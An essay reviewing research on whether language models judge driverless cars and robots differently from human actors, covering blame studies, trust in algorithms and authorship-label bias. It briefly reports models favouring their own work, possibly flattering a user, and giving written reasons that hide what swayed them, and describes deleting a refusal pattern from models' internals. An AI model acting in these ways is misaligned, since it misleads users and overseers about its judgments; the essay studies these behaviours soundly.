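Chu and colleagues used ChatGPT's public website, which makes their results hard to repeat. A company can update the model behind a website or change its hidden instructions without notice, and the researchers collected answers over several months. Almeida and colleagues instead used a dated version, gpt-4-0314, through OpenAI's programming interface. An update could explain why GPT-3.5 showed no gap on the semi-automated crash in mid-2023 but a clear one on the supermarket crash that November. The difference could also come from the story, the language or some combination of the three.

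The website also kept all the questions about a crash in one chat, so each answer could influence the next. Models were asked about their feelings before they rated blame, and in the bad-luck accidents they gave reasons as well as ratings. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because human participants also answered several questions in a row, but a model's ratings of harm and moral rightness are not independent signs of a double standard.

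The language of the prompts may have affected the size of GPT-4's exaggeration. Chu and colleagues matched Chinese prompts with Chinese participants for the semi-automated crash, and English prompts with American participants for the bad-luck accidents. But for the supermarket crash, they compared answers to English prompts with those of Chinese participants. Almeida and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT's answers varied with the language of the prompt in ways that cross-cultural studies would predict. GPT-4's English answers might therefore resemble the attitudes of English speakers more than those of the Chinese participants. Repeating the supermarket comparison with Chinese prompts or American participants would show how much of the twofold exaggeration remains when the languages match.

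Both models came from OpenAI, so the results may not apply to other companies' models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested newer models for the virtuous victim effect, in which people rate someone's moral character more highly if that person has been wronged. In a story about minor harm, ratings on a nine-point scale rose by 0.5 raw points for DeepSeek V3.1 (close to the increase for people), 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

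Even models from the same company can differ. In a story about consent, the same effect was 0.8 points for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and zero for ChatGPT 5 Instant, which answers without lengthy reasoning. DeepSeek V3.1 also showed no effect in that story, although it matched people in the one about minor harm. Chu and colleagues' two models and six crashes are too few to support a general claim about how language models judge driverless cars.

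### Newer tests leave out the human driver

Nobody appears to have repeated the blame comparison on newer models. The largest recent test involving driverless cars, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), tests models on whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid hitting someone. It uses 10,000 dilemmas that vary nine features of the possible victims and their situation, such as their age and whether they are human or animal. It estimates how much each feature changed each model's choices and compares the results with people's. The car is always driverless, so the test doesn't show whether models would judge a human driver differently.

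The same method could measure a double standard if researchers added the driver (human or machine) as a tenth feature and asked for a blame rating after each crash. The actor gap would be the average change in blame when a machine replaces the human and everything else stays the same. Thousands of varied crashes would also show whether the gap depends on fault, severity or the type of victim, which six stories cannot.

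## Do language models trust human experts more than algorithms?

Bo and colleagues measured trust instead of blame in two generations of models. In mid-2024, eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, as people do. But when the same models saw how often each had been right and had to bet on one of them, most favored the algorithm, even when it had the worse record. By January 2026, newer models had almost no overall preference in their ratings and usually bet on whichever had done better.

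These results concern trust in what an actor will do, so they are only indirect evidence about blame for what it has done. A model could trust a driverless car less than a human driver without blaming it more after a crash.

### Rating trust

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human, even when the algorithm performs as well or better. Bo and colleagues adapted two studies of this tendency. In one, Castelo and colleagues (2019) asked people how much they would trust a human or an algorithm with tasks ranging from estimating air traffic to recommending music. People trusted the algorithm less for 77% of the tasks.

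Bo and colleagues' version used 27 tasks, 26 of them from Castelo's study. For each task, the models rated their trust in a relevant professional, such as a pilot for flying a plane, and in "an algorithm" on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompt gave no information about how well either performed. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.

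All eight models trusted the human more than the algorithm on average, by between 5.14 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 30.68 points (Llama 3 70B). Five favoured the human in every task, whereas people did so in about 20 of 26. Most of the models therefore favoured the human more often than people did, but this doesn't establish that their gaps were larger.

The models also tended to show larger gaps on tasks where people did. This relationship was steeper for the larger models, even though their average gap was smaller (15.68 points, against 21.16 for the smaller models). Bo and colleagues take the steeper slope to mean that the larger models resembled people more closely. But a slope also rises when a model spreads its ratings over more of the scale, so a correlation would be a better measure of resemblance.

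Unlike Castelo's participants, the models saw both actors at once. Bo and colleagues chose this design to match their betting test, in which the model has to choose between the two. The published sample prompt also lists several tasks together, and the model fills in all the ratings at once. This layout encourages the model to rank the actors, and perhaps to repeat the same ranking for every task, which may partly explain why five models never favoured the algorithm. Separate prompts for the human and the algorithm would test this.

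The size of the gap also depended on what the machine was called. When Bo and colleagues replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent", the models favoured the human more strongly. The gap narrowed when they used an expert algorithm, such as an "autonomous driving algorithm" for driving a car, but all the models still favoured the human.

### Betting after seeing the record

The second study that Bo and colleagues adapted, by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), found that people avoid betting on an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. In the adapted version, the prompt listed ten past predictions by a professional and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. The model then had to bet $100 on either the professional or the algorithm to get the next prediction right. The six tasks included diagnosing heart disease and predicting whether an offender would reoffend.

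One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human and the algorithm each had the better record in half of the prompts. A model that always bet on the more accurate predictor would therefore bet on each half the time. The models bet on the algorithm in 69.9% of prompts about students' performance and 69.6% of those about reoffending. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 52.8% of prompts and the cardiologist in 34.6%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

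Bo and colleagues fitted a regression to the bets in each round of testing. Its coefficients imply the following chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task.

| Models | Human has the better record | Algorithm has the better record | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% | 46 |
| Larger, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% | 29 |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% | 5 |
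| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% | 3 |

When the human had the better record, the smaller models of 2024 on average chose the human less than half the time. Exceptions included GPT-4 Turbo, which generally chose the better predictor, and Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to choose at random.

To check whether the layout of the prompt explained the results, Bo and colleagues ran two of the tasks with two algorithms instead of a human and an algorithm. The models showed no consistent preference for either algorithm, which suggests that the words "human" and "algorithm" made the difference. But the check doesn't rule out an effect from the opening of the sample prompt, "We've built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist", which presents the algorithm as the user's own work. A model that tends to please its user might favour the algorithm for that reason.

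The 2024 models resembled people when they rated trust but did the opposite of people when they bet. Researchers who used only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

### The same tests in January 2026

Bo and colleagues repeated both tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each of those families. In the ratings, only GPT-5 had an average gap that differed significantly from zero, and it favoured the algorithm (p = .04). That is weak evidence, because with six models tested, there is about a one in four chance of at least one significant result even if no model has a gap.

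Yet all six models rated the algorithm above the human significantly more often than chance. Both findings can be true if a model usually rates the algorithm slightly higher but occasionally rates the human much higher. Suppose a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other 9. The average gap is zero, but the model rates the algorithm higher on two thirds of the tasks. The newer models' ratings fit this pattern, since they still favoured human experts in subjective tasks.

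In the betting test, the newer models nearly always identified the better predictor (see table), and the remaining advantage for the algorithm was no longer quite statistically significant (p = .06). A preference may remain, since in the smaller models an algorithm with the better record still had about 4.3 times the odds of attracting the bet that a human with the same record had, compared with 7.7 times in 2024. The models now tell records of 90% and 50% apart so easily that a preference has little chance to affect their bets. Closer records, such as 70% and 60%, would be a harder test.

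The models' stated preference for humans therefore went from strong to roughly neutral, with signs of a reversal, in about 18 months and no more than two generations of each family. A finding about one generation is poor evidence about the next. The GPT-4 that blamed driverless cars more than human drivers in 2023 is older than all the models whose ratings Bo and colleagues found had changed in later generations, except GPT-3.5.

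It is less clear whether the newer models have diverged from human attitudes, because the human ratings are from 2019. Bo and colleagues cite research suggesting that people have since become more favourable to AI. If so, a model with a smaller gap might match people today better than Castelo's participants. Nobody gave the trust questions to new human participants in January 2026.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with the newer ratings. It found that models asked to recommend options in several fields repeatedly put those related to AI first. This evidence is only loosely related, however, because recommending AI as a subject to study or invest in is different from trusting an algorithm with a task.

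### Trust in humans or trust in experts?

Castelo's tasks compare a professional with a plain algorithm, so the gap may reflect the professional's expertise as much as their being human. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, come closer to separating the two. They gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers attributed to experts, friends or other language models. In a typical prompt, nine domain experts had all answered "no". The attributed answers were right only half the time, so they were uninformative.

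The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. When all nine sources gave the same wrong answer, the models agreed with them at these rates:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models, within two percentage points on each set of questions. The figures for moral judgment overstate the sources' effect, because the models often answered those questions wrongly without any prompting, but the difference between experts and language models is still large.

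Bajaj and Tiganj then set one human against one language model. When the model being tested changed its original answer, it sided with a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases. It sided with a human friend in only 28% to 40%, usually choosing the other language model instead. These models deferred to expertise and did not favor a human who lacked it.

The experiment had no expert machine, so it can't show whether one would have been as persuasive as a human expert. Bo and colleagues found that calling the algorithm an expert narrowed the gap without closing it, which suggests that an expert machine would have been less persuasive, at least for the models of 2024. A complete test would include an expert human, a non-expert human, an expert machine and a non-expert machine.

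### One text, two labels

Researchers can also study trust by changing who supposedly wrote a text. This comparison is cleaner than most because the text itself stays the same.

People usually prefer work they believe a human wrote, but the size of the preference depends on how researchers measure it. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, readers rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average when they learned AI was involved. *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, found that raters favoured texts labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%, even though they couldn't tell human and AI texts apart without the labels.

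For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Between April and June 2025, 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw the versions correctly labeled as human or AI, and some saw the labels swapped.

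| Labels | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Effect of swapping correct labels | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The models reacted about 2.5 times as strongly as people, and all 13 showed a larger effect than people did. The effect was smallest for Llama 4 Maverick and largest for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

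GPT-4 was asked to write a lipogram without the letter "e", but its attempt used the letter nine times. The models chose this passage 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when it was credited to a human. People chose it less often when it was credited to a human, 18% of the time instead of 39%, but this may be chance because only about 30 people saw each version.

Some of the effect may come from a famous author's prestige, because the human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found an effect of similar size. They did not repeat it on people, so the ratio of 2.5 between models and people applies only to the original labels.

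The answer format may also enlarge the models' effect because, as with the yes-or-no questions discussed earlier, a slight preference can decide a model's choice every time.

### When people follow the label and models don't

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Label Over Logic?*. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either the same kind of label on every comment or no labels.

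People rated the flawed comments 3.35 on average when the label credited a human, 2.53 when it credited an AI, and 2.40 when there was no label. The difference between the two labels came from people being more lenient when they believed a human had written the comment, since the AI label did not lower their ratings. For comments without a fallacy, the label made little difference.

Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied slightly between labels, but no two labels' ratings differed significantly. In this test, the models did not reproduce the double standard that people clearly showed.

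The kind of text being judged probably explains part of the disagreement with Haverals and Martin. Whether a comment contains a fallacy doesn't depend on who wrote it, but readers can reasonably disagree about what makes a good imitation of Cockney. *The Silent Judge* (2025) supports this explanation. It measured how often GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first of two texts when one was labeled human and the other AI, and then swapped the labels. The swap changed that rate by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini with creative stories, but by only 4 and 6 with factual answers.

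The studies also differ in their tasks and models. Haverals and Martin's evaluators saw both labels side by side, while Nahar and colleagues' evaluators saw one label at a time and gave ratings. Nahar and colleagues also used some newer models. Running both tasks on the same models would show which of these differences matters.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found that six models tended to prefer texts credited to experts, followed by humans, language models and unknown sources, in that order. The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the source, so asking models to explain their choices would not reveal this preference reliably.

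An AI label may also mean something different to a model than to a person, because a model might take it to refer to itself or to a competitor. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models most commonly scored work higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. A test that credits a text to "an AI" could mix both effects.

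### Smaller effects in the newest models

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three of the newest models with a subtler cue. He asked them to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename ("Document", "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_ChatGPT"). Each model rated every version 152 times. He then repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models.

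Popov reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored his documents higher when the filename credited an AI. However, he compared those scores with an average that combined filenames crediting a human, Sergey, and filenames that credited no one. His published results contain enough comparisons to separate these two conditions.

| Model | Sergey's name, compared with no name | An AI's name, compared with no name | AI's name minus Sergey's | AI names minus human names, AI-written texts |
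|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.13 |

Sonnet gave Popov's own documents the same score under the human name and the AI names. It seemed to favour AI only because it gave the file with no name a lower score. All three models scored the AI-written texts higher under human names, by little more than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale.

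These effects are measured on a different scale from the 34-percentage-point swing, so they may not be as small as they look beside it. A tenth of a point could decide a choice between two passages that a model rates almost equally. A filename is also easier to overlook than a label stating who wrote the text. Popov's study had no human participants, so we can't tell whether the models reacted more or less than people would.

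Some individual documents also showed much larger effects than the averages. Sonnet scored Popov's sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but scored his book extract 0.56 points lower. To compare models with people, researchers would need to give both the same texts, and enough of them that one or two could not determine the result.

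## Why do models shift their judgments in some tests and not in others?

Nobody has established why a model blames a driverless car more than a driver in one test and shows no double standard in another. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for the double standard in people. A machine's accident may provoke stronger negative feelings, people may see the machine's action as more intentional, or they may see the machine as having less agency, meaning less ability to plan and act. GPT-4's ratings contradict the intention explanation and give little support to the feelings explanation, but the agency explanation is harder to rule out. Other possible explanations apply only to models, such as post-training, which researchers have tested only indirectly.

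### Stronger negative feelings

Liu and Du, who wrote the semi-automated crash scenario, argued that a crash caused by a machine feels worse and that this feeling increases blame. Their participants rated their negative feeling at 7.81 out of 10 when the machine caused the crash and 7.04 when the driver did. Chu and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4 (8.95 and 8.35), but GPT-3.5 showed no gap in either feeling or blame for that crash. In these results, the gaps in feeling and blame were either both present or both absent.

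In the supermarket crash, people blamed the machine much more than the driver but felt equally bad about both versions, so feeling cannot explain their double standard there. GPT-4 still reported feeling worse about the machine's crash, but that gap was smaller than in the other crash (0.39 points versus 0.60), while its blame gap was larger (2.92 versus 0.71). If reported feeling drove GPT-4's blame, the two gaps should have moved in the same direction. The crashes differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

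Chu and colleagues reject the explanation for a different reason, that a language model probably has no feelings to act on. The models' answers about feeling are also hard to interpret. In the semi-automated crash, 42% of GPT-3.5's answers about feeling were the neutral 5, and it sometimes added that a language model has no genuine emotions. A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, though it is conjecture. People who write about being upset often also write about who is to blame, so a model could learn to link the two without feeling anything.

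### Perceived intention

Hidalgo and colleagues suggested that people judge a machine's accident more harshly because they see it as more intentional. If the same were true of models, a model that judged the car more harshly should also rate its action as more intentional. As described earlier, GPT-4 did the opposite in the four bad-luck accidents.

The contradiction is only partial, because Chu and colleagues asked about intention in one study and about blame in the other two. GPT-4 could have seen the car as more intentional in the supermarket crash, where its blame gap was largest. That seems unlikely, since it explained its low ratings by saying that a car follows programmed algorithms, which would be true in any crash.

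### Perceived agency

The most developed explanation comes from Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*. They asked 625 people in the UK to judge nine scenarios about an actor called Alice. One was a crash caused by a falling tree, almost identical to an accident that Chu and colleagues later gave to the models. Each participant read that Alice was a human or one of four machines, with high or low agency and high or low experience, which here means the ability to feel. They rated how wrong, harmful and intentional her actions were, and the researchers fitted an equation to the ratings:

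wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention + d

All ratings run from 0 to 1. The table gives the fitted weights. The last two columns, calculated from these weights, show how wrong people would find a serious accident (harm 0.9, intention 0.1) and a serious deliberate harm (0.9 for both).

| Alice is | a | b | c | d | Accident | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.161 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
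| A machine with low agency | 0.380 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| A machine with high agency | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 0.198 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

People judge a low-agency machine mostly by the harm it does, so its accidents look worse than a human's and its deliberate harms look less bad. Describing the machine as having more agency nearly removes both differences. Experience had no reliable effect, so the equations don't include it.

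Other evidence seems to show that more agency brings more blame, whereas in the equations it makes an accident less wrong. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave people accounts of workplace and other accidents that called the same device either "an autonomous robot" or "a machine". The robot label raised perceived agency by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and blame by about as much. In another experiment, people blamed a more sophisticated military robot more for a girl's death (3.53 points) than a simpler one (2.95).

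The two results are compatible if wrongness and blame work differently. People may need to see some agency in a thing before they can blame it, yet judge the accidents it causes as more wrong when they see little agency in it. This is conjecture, and Dawtry and Callan never compared a robot with a human. If it is right, perceived agency predicts different gaps between robots and humans for different questions, so a researcher has to specify the question before testing the idea on a model.

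GPT-4's ratings of the bad-luck accidents fit the equation for low-agency machines surprisingly well. It rated the car's action 0.08 points more harmful and 0.08 points less intentional than the driver's. If it weighed harm and intention as people do when judging a human, these differences would make the car's action about 0.02 points less wrong than the driver's. With the weights for low-agency machines, the car's action would be 0.08 to 0.16 points more wrong. GPT-4 rated it 0.08 points less morally right. This calculation assumes an intention rating of 0.1 for the driver and harm between 0.3 and 0.8. A single match like this could easily be a coincidence.

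### What the models said about their reasons

The models' explanations offer little support for agency or the other human explanations. Chu and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o, summarise and compare the reasons given for the human and machine crashes, without telling it which model had written them. They found no difference that matched the human explanations, and they report that the models never mentioned the machine's agency.

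For the bad-luck accidents, however, the models gave the car's lack of intent, consciousness and moral agency as a reason to hold it *less* responsible. This is consistent with their denial only if the denial concerns the harsher judgments.

When GPT-4 explained who had caused the death in the supermarket crash, it mentioned the human driver's *inability* to handle the situation safely and the automated system's *failure* to do so. This contrast is more interesting than Chu and colleagues allow, because it suggests a higher standard for the machine, as if a system should have coped where a person could not. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence, though, because they can leave out what influenced its answer, as the tests of labelled texts showed.

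### Attitudes absorbed from text

The simplest explanation specific to models is that they learn people's attitudes toward machines from the text people write. If so, a model's judgments of robots and humans should differ in the same direction as people's, and the difference should already be present before any chat training.

Chu and colleagues doubt that inheritance is the full explanation, because they would expect a model that repeated human attitudes to match people more consistently. Their objection holds only if what people write agrees with how they answer surveys. Someone who writes about driverless cars may well state that a computer has no intentions, then rate a particular crash as somewhat intentional in a survey. A model trained on that writing would pick up the statement and reverse the survey result. GPT-4's rating of intention could therefore be inherited too, though nobody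 has tested this.

GPT-4 shared people's double standards more consistently than GPT-3.5 did, which also fits the idea that models inherit these standards from their training text. Chu and colleagues cite research in which more powerful GPT models showed stronger stereotypes, perhaps because a better predictor captures more of what is in its training text. But in the trust experiments, the preference for human experts in models' ratings faded as the models improved between 2024 and 2026.

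The existing evidence doesn't allow a useful comparison between raw models and their chat versions, which would be the obvious test. The only raw model in the tests of everyday behaviour, GPT-3, showed no gap in intention or desirability, but it also failed to match people on anything else, so it may not have been able to do the task.

### Recall of published studies

A model might instead have memorized the published results. It should then match people better on stories from the literature than on new ones, but Chu and colleagues found the reverse. GPT-4's blame gap was largest for the supermarket crash, which had no published ratings, and GPT-3.5 showed a blame gap only there. GPT-4 also departed from people's answers about the bad-luck accidents, even though Hidalgo and colleagues had published those answers in 2021.

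The models may also have memorized the conclusion without the numbers, which is harder to rule out. The Society for Risk Analysis announced in 2021 that people blame a vehicle's automation more than its driver. A model that had learned this could apply it to any crash, including a new one. To rule this out, researchers would need to find a double standard that nobody had described before the model's training data ended, and test it on people and the model at about the same time.

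### Training a model to deny that machines have minds

Developers train chat models not to claim that they are conscious, because such claims can mislead users. This training might also affect what the models say about other machines. If so, chat models should attribute little mind to a car or robot and rate its actions as unintentional, as GPT-4 did.

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) looked for such spreading in three small open models, Llama-3-8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Safety training leaves a pattern in a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues deleted that pattern and compared the altered models with the originals to estimate the training's effects. They asked the models to rate how far various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10,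 and also put the questions about non-human things to 500 people.

| Mind attributed to | People | Original models | Models without the refusal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Humans | not reported | 7.00 | 7.57 |

The refusal pattern lowered how much mind models attributed to everything except humans, where the difference could be due to chance. For technology, it brought the models down to almost exactly the average among people. This counts somewhat against the idea that post-training makes models see machines differently from people, since the trained models and people agree on a general questionnaire.

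Models and people may still judge particular stories differently. People attribute hardly any mind to technology in general, but they rated the driverless car's accident as more intentional than the driver's. A model trained to state that machines lack minds may apply that rule to the crash too, even though people don't apply their own general view there. This would explain GPT-4's reversal on intention, but it is conjecture, and Kim and colleagues did not ask about blame.

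Deleting the refusal pattern is also an imperfect way to undo training, because it might make a model more likely to agree with any claim, including that the ocean has a mind. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the raw and chat versions of Llama-3-8B directly. They represented "unsafe" and "attributes a mind to non-humans" as directions in the model's internal activity. Two directions are unrelated if the angle between them is 90° and opposed if it is larger. Chat training widened the angle from 100° to 110°. When they replaced mental qualities in the questions with physical ones such as durability, they found no significant change. Training therefore seems to have linked machine minds with unsafe answers, but the shift is modest and comes from one small model.

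The comparison with people is also less settled than the table suggests. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report by the same team on the same three models, found that the original models attributed less mind to technology, including robots, than people did on average. But its discussion section describes them as attributing too much mind to technology.

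### The wording of the question

If wording explains the mixed results, the gap between a model's judgments of humans and machines should change with the question even when the story stays the same. The crash studies hint at this, since GPT-4 consistently held the machine more responsible only when the question also covered its manufacturer. Post-training may combine with wording here, because a model trained to say that a car has no moral agency can still blame the company when the question includes it.

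Some of this variation may have nothing to do with whether the actor is a robot. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared how models and people judge patients who drink, smoke, take drugs or eat badly. Models matched people on whether the patients were responsible for their behaviour. Models that reason at length also matched people on whether the patients were responsible for the resulting disease, but the other models held the patients notably less responsible than people did. A model that differs from people on one question about a robot might therefore differ in the same way when the actor is human, so each question needs its own version with a human actor.

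Wording can't explain GPT-4's harsher ratings of harm and moral rightness, since those questions never mentioned a manufacturer.

The amount of text that differs between the robot and human versions of a story may matter as well. The automated-vehicle version of the supermarket crash includes a description of such vehicles, while a story about a robot nurse may differ from its human version by a word or two. GPT-4 showed its largest gap in the supermarket crash and mostly missed the gaps people showed for everyday behaviour.

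*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, a 2025 paper by Sarah Schröder and colleagues, offers some evidence that models overlook small changes in wording. The researchers changed a few words, or a single letter, in 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. In one original scenario, a person cuts off an elder's beard to *shame* him, and in the new version, to *shave* him. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People rated a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners at 2.60 and one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81.

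| Who rated | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Replacing "nurse" with "robot nurse" is a similarly small edit, so a model that skims over small changes would show little or no double standard. The comparison is limited because none of the 30 scenarios had a machine as the actor, and some of the new versions were bizarre enough to confuse people, such as one about shutting a lift door on an elderly mosquito. Models also reacted strongly to one-word labels when they had to choose between a human's passage and an AI's, perhaps because the label was the most obvious difference. Researchers could easily test whether models skim over small changes by adding a paragraph of neutral description to both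 versions of a story, or to neither, and measuring the double standard each time.

### A model's verdict and its forecast of people's

Most tests don't establish whether the model is giving its own verdict or predicting what a typical participant would say. A prompt that invites it to take part in a survey, for example, could elicit either. A model could correctly predict that people blame robots more without blaming them more in its own verdicts.

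*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how far the two can diverge. Its scenarios describe someone who witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault, and vary the seriousness of the crime and the witness's closeness to the criminal, from stranger to family member. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it themselves.

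On average, the models judged reporting the crime to be right in over 90% of cases, and chose to report about as often when asked what they would do themselves. They predicted that people would report in only about half of cases. The predicted rate fell sharply when the person was close to the criminal, and the models' explanations cited loyalty. This suggests that they had learned something about how relationships sway people, but closeness had much less effect on their own decisions.

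The study had no machine actor, and its models forecast what people do, not how they judge. Its check against human opinion is also weak, because the four annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, while the models forecast whether it would be. Post-training is a plausible cause of the gap between "should" and "would". The size of the gap differed between two kinds of chat training on the open model OLMo, but the researchers did not test a version without chat training, so the gap may have existed before it.

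The result of a test with robots could depend entirely on whether it asks a model for its own verdict or for a forecast of what most people would say. Suppose people give a robot 10 more points of blame than a human. A model might blame both equally in its own verdict but forecast a gap of 12. The ratio of the model's gap to the human gap would then be 0 for the verdict and 1.2 for the forecast. A psychologist who wants to simulate participants needs the forecast, while a roboticist whose machine acts on the model's judgments needs the verdict. No published test appears to have asked for both with a robot as the actor.

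### Similar verdicts on different grounds

A model may reach the same verdict as people in a different way. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher, September 2026) compared five models with people who had judged a doctor. The doctor either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much ratings on a six-point scale changed when the doctor reported the fraud.

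| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models judged the doctor who spoke up more favorably. But people suspected some hostility in the report and saw no extra kindness, whereas every model inferred kindness. People who suspected hostility also rated the doctor's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

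GPT-4's crash ratings show a similar pattern: it agreed with people that the car's action was worse but disagreed about whether the car meant it. Neither study looked inside a model. Wu and Dreher warn that links between ratings given in the same answer do not reveal how a person or a model arrived at them. The models' ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which can artificially weaken such links. In both cases, then, it is an inference that models process these judgments differently from people.

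Changing how the machine is described would test that inference better than comparing ratings. In Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo's equations, describing a machine as able to plan and act cuts the gap in wrongness between human and machine actors from about 0.16 to 0.04 for a serious accident. If a model's gap also shrank after the same change, that would be evidence that it depends on agency, as people's seems to. If it didn't, the model's agreement with people on the original story would have come from something else.

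## Should a language model judge robots and humans by different standards?

A model that copies a human double standard copies a mistake only if people have no good reason for the double standard. Chu and colleagues call people's harsher judgment of driverless cars a bias, but they leave open whether it is a prejudice or a reasonable response to a new technology. Other researchers suspect that people hold machines and humans to different duties. If people are right to do so, a model that ignores whether the actor is a robot or a human would give a robot the wrong instructions.

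### Prejudice, or a higher standard?

The argument that the double standard is a prejudice is most convincing for bad-luck accidents. If a pedestrian runs into the road too late for anyone to brake, a human driver and a driverless car have done the same thing with the same result, so blaming the car more looks like judging it for being a machine.

A model could spread that prejudice widely, because millions of people might ask the same chatbot who was to blame for a crash. Chu and colleagues warn that models can magnify social biases and that people who hear a model's opinions may become more biased. The double standard may not fade as models improve, since GPT-4 showed it more consistently than GPT-3.5, although newer models' weaker preference for human experts suggests that it might.

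A prejudice against driverless cars could also lead to more deaths. Suppose these cars would cause 60 deaths where human drivers cause 100. If harsher blame for those 60 deaths kept the cars off the road, 40 more people would die.

Chu and colleagues, however, list three possible justifications for judging robots more harshly than humans: scepticism about an unfamiliar technology, a higher standard for machines than for biologically limited humans, and social pressure to improve the technology.

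Scepticism about driverless cars makes sense because thousands of them may run the same software and share the same fault, whereas one driver's crash is little evidence about other drivers. But this reason weakens as evidence about the cars accumulates. A model trained on older text might still give sceptical answers after the evidence had removed the grounds for them.

The higher standard fits the human results better. It predicts the largest gap where a human has an excuse that a machine lacks, such as slow reactions. People's blame gap was larger in the supermarket crash, where nobody was at fault, than in the semi-automated crash, where someone was, although the stories differed in other ways too. But a higher standard is fair only if the machine could have done better, and no software can stop a car in less distance than its brakes allow. The hardest part of the double standard to defend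 is that people and GPT-4 rated the car's action as more *harmful* than the driver's. A higher standard can't explain this, since the victim's injuries are the same whoever is driving.

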